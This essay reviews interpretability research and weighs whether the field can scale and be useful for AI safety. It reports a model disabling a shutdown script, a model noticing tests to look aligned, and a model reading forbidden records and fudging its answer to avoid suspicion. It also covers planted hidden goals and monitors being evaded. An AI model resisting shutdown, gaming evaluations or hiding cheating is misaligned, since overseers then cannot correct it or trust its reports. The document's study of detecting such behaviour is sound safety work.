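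The number of neuron pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. The largest model in the table has about 160 times as many neurons as GPT-2 XL but more than 26,000 times as many pairs, so nobody will check them all even if each check becomes 1,000 times cheaper. Nanda's worry about dangerous combinations of harmless neurons is therefore also a worry about cost. One way around this is to check only neurons that influence each other. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness on a simple grammar task. If a model had 10,000 such tasks and their circuits never overlapped, that would be a billion connections, or $20 million at two cents each. This is affordable, but someone would have to list the tasks, which is hardest for behaviour that nobody expects.

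Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports the storage and computing time needed to record a large model's activations. Goodfire recorded one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on 3 billion tokens, or about half of English Wikipedia. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes. Each machine with eight graphics chips processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines finished in six hours. A more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. The engineers used the data to train a sparse autoencoder, which let them steer the model's reasoning while it worked on a problem.

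This takes little computation compared with training the model. Storing the activations is harder, since 60 layers would need about 2,000 terabytes, though a program can analyse them as it goes and discard them. The number of tokens is also a limit, since something that happens once in a billion tokens would appear about three times, which is too few examples to label it with confidence.

### AI agents as interpreters

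The estimate assumes that AI writes the labels, which it already does to some extent. Cammarata used AI tools for his audits, and *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports his view that agents could do much of the analysis at scale. In *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, Goodfire's chief technology officer discusses a research agent that costs about $1,000 a month. ARC's researchers use AI extensively, and ARC is hiring someone to automate more of its work.

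*NeuronScope* shows how agents currently explain a neuron. They break the text that activates it into simple, falsifiable conditions. A clustering step merges equivalent conditions, and the agents explain each cluster as a separate meaning. One neuron might respond both to expressions of cause and to certain uses of prepositions. This is a sensible way to handle neurons with several meanings, but the version without a final round of refinement scored only about 0.45 in the Llama layer, where 1 would be perfect. Either the agents still miss much of what the neuron responds to, or its activity doesn't reduce to a few short descriptions. The average of five meanings is also hard to reconcile with Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, unless most of the five derive from a single meaning.

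*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether a model can learn to explain its own internal computations better than other models can. The results generally favour the model that explains itself. This could make labelling less work, but relying on it for safety is worrying because a deceptive model could misreport its own computations.

Small error rates matter more when researchers combine labels. If each label has a 90% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, there is about a 9% chance that every label is right in a circuit of 23 neurons, like the one Arora and colleagues drew for the Dallas question. At 99% per label, the chance is 79%. Researchers can correct mistakes by intervening on the circuit, as Arora and colleagues did, but each intervention takes additional work.

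Agents are probably most reliable where a program can check their work. For example, they can run millions of automated tests of whether a label predicts a neuron's activity on new text. But Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks can also get high scores, so agents that aim only for a good score could label many features that training never produced. Deciding which tests matter is harder to automate. Christiano warns in *Returning to ARC* that strategic and conceptual work by AI systems may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, leaving people as the bottleneck. If so, labels will become easy to produce well before it becomes easy to establish whether they amount to an understanding of the network.

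### Rare behaviours and guarantees

Even if researchers could map a large network with reasonable effort, edge cases would remain a problem. Testing alone handles them badly. If a model passes a million random tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in a million. A service that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. Random tests provide even less evidence about prompts unlike the ones tested.

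Understanding the mechanism could in principle give much better estimates of rare behavior than testing alone. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only when three conditions hold together, and each holds on one prompt in 1,000. If the conditions are independent, this happens once in a billion prompts, so 10,000 tests would almost certainly miss it. But the same tests would show each condition about ten times, and someone who knew how the conditions combine could calculate the risk. That calculation depends on independence, and if the conditions always occur together, the true rate is one in 1,000. ARC hopes to make estimates of this kind for questions that sampling can't answer, such as whether a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

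A guarantee is stricter than an estimate. Hadad and colleagues look for circuits that provably agree with the full network on a whole region of inputs, and not only on the examples that someone tried. If $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ the circuit and $x$ an input, they require

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-x\| \le \epsilon.$$

For an image, this means the circuit's scores stay within $\delta$ of the network's under any change to the pixels that totals at most $\epsilon$.

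A tiny network shows why testing a circuit on sampled inputs isn't enough. Let $f_G(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.1-x)$, and let the circuit keep only the first term. On test inputs of 0.2 and 0.3 the second term is zero, so the circuit matches the network exactly. Over the whole range from 0 to 0.4, the second term can reach 0.1, so the circuit stays within a tolerance of $\delta = 0.1$ but not $\delta = 0.05$. To check a real network over a whole range of inputs, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit next to the network, give both the same input, and use a verification program to bound the difference between their outputs. They also have a version that varies the activations outside the circuit, so they don't have to choose arbitrarily between zero ablation, mean ablation and patching.

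Hadad and colleagues found that, on standard image classifiers, circuits found by sampling lost their faithfulness under even infinitesimal changes to the input, while their method certified that its circuits stayed faithful near the chosen inputs. The method takes considerable computation because its search needs many checks, and each check is a verification problem. They tested it on image models common in verification research, which are far smaller than language models. For text, it is also unclear which prompts should count as near the original, since changing one word can change the whole meaning. Even a perfect certificate would show only that the circuit matches the network near the chosen inputs, and people would still have to understand the circuit.

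Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose to address the edge-case problem by bounding the influence of whatever an explanation leaves out. They borrow from renormalisation, a set of methods in physics for moving from a detailed description of a system to a coarser one while tracking which details still matter. For example, a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, because almost none of that detail matters at the larger scale. Greenspan and colleagues hope to find the natural scales of a neural network and identify when fine detail can be safely ignored. Their paper is a research agenda, and they do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense.

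The agenda would meet Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection if fine details in a network had only small effects, which is plausible for much ordinary behaviour. But Arora and colleagues could change Llama's answer on most of 50 similar questions by adjusting a single neuron. A model with a hidden trigger would be an extreme case, because a detail that almost never matters would drastically change the model's behaviour when triggered. Either a bound on the omitted details would then be too loose to be useful, or the explanation would have to include the trigger, so someone would first have to find it.

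## How much understanding does the programme need to be useful?

Any explanation of a model that leaves out a hidden trigger can fail, but many uses of interpretability don't need an explanation that complete. People disagree about whether the field is tractable partly because they disagree about what it is for.

### What researchers want from interpretability

Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for the most demanding aim, a full understanding of how networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares the usual ways of investigating a model to debugging a program with print statements. Each experiment gives a little information, and it is easy to piece the results together into a wrong picture. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks such understanding matters most when two explanations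 predict the same behaviour, as with an honest model and one that behaves well only to avoid being caught. He also expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible and wants to measure progress with tests that are hard to pass. In one test, researchers describe when each feature is active, generate activations from the descriptions alone, and run the model on those activations. This is much harsher than scoring descriptions one at a time, because their combined errors would badly corrupt the input to later layers. In another test, causal scrubbing, researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that this makes no difference, then check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing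 technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests Gao knows of.

He does see progress on weaker tests. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. As he acknowledges, they trained their models to be sparse, so the comparison somewhat favours the newer work. A next step would be an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

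One commenter on Gao's essay argued that full understanding is unattainable because a person can't hold so much detail in mind, which is close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's reason. Looking up details as needed doesn't solve this, since a confident answer to one question still requires an argument that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Researchers could settle for answers that are only more reliable than those from other methods, but then it is unclear what makes the aim ambitious.

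Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up the ambitious aim of near-complete reverse-engineering in late 2025, and explains why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable task on current models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They think the evidence shows that networks have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that researchers have made little progress on. They answer "Maybe?" to the objection that they are just giving up, and add that their actual goal doesn't require near-complete reverse-engineering.

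The simplest method sometimes doesn't involve looking inside the model at all. The team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

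The least demanding hope is to find partial signals. Detecting whether a model is lying requires something inside the model that differs between lies and honest statements, but it may not require knowing how the model chooses between "is" and "was". Sceptics reply that the signal may be weak, because whether a statement is a lie could depend on parts of the computation that nobody has examined.

A weak signal can still be useful if a more accurate check follows it. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. It flags about 10,100 conversations, of which 90 are dangerous. A slower check, such as another model that reads each flagged conversation in full, then only has to examine about 1% of the traffic. Google DeepMind's companion essay recommends this arrangement. It also recommends trying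 to establish what a model was doing in one suspicious case, which is much easier than proving that the model is never dangerous.

The strongest argument for wanting more understanding is that a model trained against a signal may learn to hide it, a familiar worry that another commenter on Gao's essay raised. This worry applies to most practical safety methods, but the commenter thought that a deep understanding would be harder to evade and would help developers correct the cause of a problem. This seems right, but it is a reason to value full understanding and is little evidence about whether anyone can achieve it.

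### Dictionaries against simple probes

Researchers can test a partial signal without settling what a network's real parts are. They usually use a linear probe, which learns weights $w$ from labelled examples and scores each new activation $x$ by $w\cdot x$. With a sparse autoencoder, the classifier can use a few dictionary items that people have already labelled instead of all the numbers in $x$.

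The relation between the two is easy to write down. If $e$ is the part of $x$ that the dictionary fails to rebuild, then

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot e.$$

A linear probe can use every term of the sum, while a classifier restricted to 20 items can use only 20 of them and not $e$. Researchers hoped the restriction would help, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful items should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

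Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this by training classifiers to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen and misleading cases, such as a request that looks harmful but only asks for synonyms of its key words. The scores below are the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

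| Classifier | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction | about 0.998 | about 0.95 |
| About 20 dictionary items | nearly perfect | clearly worse than the linear probe |
| One dictionary item | much worse | much worse |

Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite result. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. They give several possible reasons and suspect that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, and the drop from 0.999 to 0.95 supports this explanation. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones.

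The dictionary did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They fixed the data, which presumably also improved the linear probe that outperformed the dictionary.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked the same question about 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and tests it on new data. Adding dictionary-based classifiers to the options changed the choice on 14 tasks and slightly lowered the average result. The researchers then made the tasks harder with very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test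 data unlike the training data. These conditions should have favoured the dictionary, but adding it still made no consistent difference. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) repeatedly looked good at first, but their advantage shrank when the two built a better alternative. For example, SAE classifiers that used only the last token of each text won on 2.2% of tasks. Letting them use every token raised this to 19.6%, while the competing probe still used only the last token. When that probe could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

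Neither study gives much evidence about whether the dictionary's items are the network's real units. A commenter on the takeaways post argued that even an ideal dictionary could do worse than a linear probe, because a task such as detecting logical entailment may depend on dozens of features, or on none that the model represents at the chosen layer. The probe needs only a direction that separates the two groups of examples, and people don't need to understand what else that direction contains. Nanda told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert to probes".

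### Searching for a planted goal

All these tests put the dictionaries at a disadvantage because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. If someone can collect labelled examples of a concept, a probe is hard to beat. Autoencoders ought to be most useful when nobody knows what the problem is, since they learn their dictionaries without labels.

*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* recounts how Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a situation by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. Autoencoders helped extract it, but the investigators also had a dataset containing some of the documents used to plant the goal, and those were obviously suspicious. Nanda's team remarks that some of the solutions therefore amounted to "a fancy semantic search", and doubts that this would work on a model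 that had acquired a hidden goal on its own. In that setup, the dictionary's labels only had to lead people to the right documents, whether or not they matched the parts the model computes with.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) partly removed this weakness by replacing the dictionary with ordinary text. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. One benchmark has AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, meaning one trained to pursue something its developers don't want. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the training data.

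This result is better for interpretability than the earlier exercise, but it gives more reason to doubt that researchers must first find the network's parts, because the descriptions don't divide the activation into units. The training rewards descriptions for letting the second copy rebuild the activation, not explicitly for being accurate, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

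### Features in system cards

By 2026 these tools had become part of how Anthropic tests its models before release. The first well-known case came in 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, and one reason was that it had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers can reduce this kind of recognition by steering. They average the activations on prompts that present a situation as a test, subtract the average on matched prompts that don't, and then remove some of the resulting direction $v$ while the model runs:

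$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{test}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no test}}, \qquad x' = x - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. After Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Nanda's team uses this as its main example of useful interpretability, and notes that directions from sparse autoencoders did no better. The method relies on the model representing "this is a test" roughly as a direction, but doesn't need anything close to a full list of features. The team considers it possible but unlikely that the direction carries some tendency to misbehave, in which case subtracting it would create the problem it appears to reveal.

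Anthropic (2026) checked for this more carefully in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing. It steered an early version of the model against three such directions and used random directions as a control. Steering against the three moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted help with something harmful, while the random directions had smaller or insignificant effects.

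The card also describes Anthropic using dictionary items on a much larger scale. Anthropic picked items related to concepts such as deception, cheating and distress, sampled transcripts from the model's training, and flagged those where an item was more active than on 99% of a reference set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded those where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and people reviewed the worst. In one transcript they found, an item labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score.

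It is hard to say how much the features added. In another case, from an internal coding session, the model had orders not to read certain database records, but it saw the answer to its task and submitted it anyway. It deliberately widened its margin of error to look less suspicious, and wrote in its reasoning that the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone who read the transcript could have caught this. The features did add evidence that the text couldn't easily provide. None of the worrying ones were active when the model wrote the query that exposed the answer, and the ones for cheating became active only afterwards, which suggests that the exposure was an accident.

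For this sort of monitoring, a feature only has to be active more often when something is wrong. Predicting the effect of changing a feature requires more understanding, and the labels were poor guides to those effects. When Anthropic increased the activation of a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a case where the model was searching for passwords and other credentials, the model searched less because it began to call the task unsafe and refuse. Decreasing the activation also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered it and did the task in ordinary ways. In some other cases, a moderate increase made bad behaviour more common and a large one made it rarer. A correct label for what the feature responds to would not have been enough to predict these effects.

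The items also did little to explain why the model changed during training. Their effects on behaviour often shifted as training went on, so Anthropic struggled to trace a change in behaviour to a change in any particular item. It sometimes found the cause by searching the training data for phrases from the bad behaviour, which requires no interpretability.

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5 states that interpretability shows the model "is aware" that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. The evidence in the earlier card would support a more cautious claim, that representations associated with rule-breaking are active at the time. Those representations might reflect the topic of the text as well as a judgement about it.

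### Replies to sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) responds to the objection that large networks are inherently beyond understanding. He argues that biologists aren't discouraged by living things, which should be harder to study than systems that people built. This is a good reason to try to understand networks, though people designed only the training procedure.

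Potts answers the charge that interpretability hasn't improved AI systems with examples. In 2013, researchers built the best image classifier of the time with the help of a method for tracing a classifier's decisions. The discovery of induction heads, the attention heads behind the "Aunt Sally" completions, led to better designs for a rival kind of language model. These are real successes, and each came from understanding one mechanism or weakness. Potts also counts free-form analysis by engineers as interpretability. This makes the field's usefulness hard to deny, but it provides little evidence about whether features and circuits are worth pursuing.

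Potts concedes that judging a model's safety does not yet depend on interpretability. In 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed this in its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no role. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

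The Sonnet 4.5 case, a few months later, fits that description fairly well, because a behavioural test had failed and steering helped to repair it. The need for interpretability may be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which long aimed at full mechanistic understanding, has moved mainly to work that should affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He says this is partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain its resistance to shutdown. That method works better than interpretability today, but it could become less useful as models become more capable.

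### Signs of progress

The ambitious and pragmatic camps disagree about the goal, but the same few developments would tell both of them something.

| What to watch | Advance | Stall | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's strongest tests | Some method scores above zero on an ordinary language model | Scores stay at zero and papers keep to weaker tests | Zero in late 2025 |
| Finding problems nobody has specified | Tools find hidden goals without the training data, in models where nobody planted them | Advantages disappear when the alternatives improve | Success on one benchmark with planted misalignment |
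| Changing a feature | Its label and connections predict the effect | Researchers have to try each one | Turning one item up or down had the same effect |
| Explaining what training did | Features identify the cause of a new behaviour | Searching the data works better | Searching the data worked better in some cases |

Some popular measures are poor signs of understanding or usefulness. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved how accurately they reconstruct activations, but says this taught it little about whether they were a route to understanding models. Kantamneni and Engels found that newer designs with better reconstruction were no better for classification, beyond differences that could be due to chance.

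Excitement about a result doesn't show how useful it is either. Mowshowitz reports that when Cammarata published his essay on clean neurons, one person at OpenAI suggested it might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning, while another observer said that interpretability researchers, including Gao, were calling it "fine". The essay's claims could be relevant to every row of the table, since readable neurons would make it easier to find unexpected problems and trace their causes. So far the published evidence is mostly about how many neurons have a clear meaning, with much less about what people can do with such neurons that they can't do with a probe.
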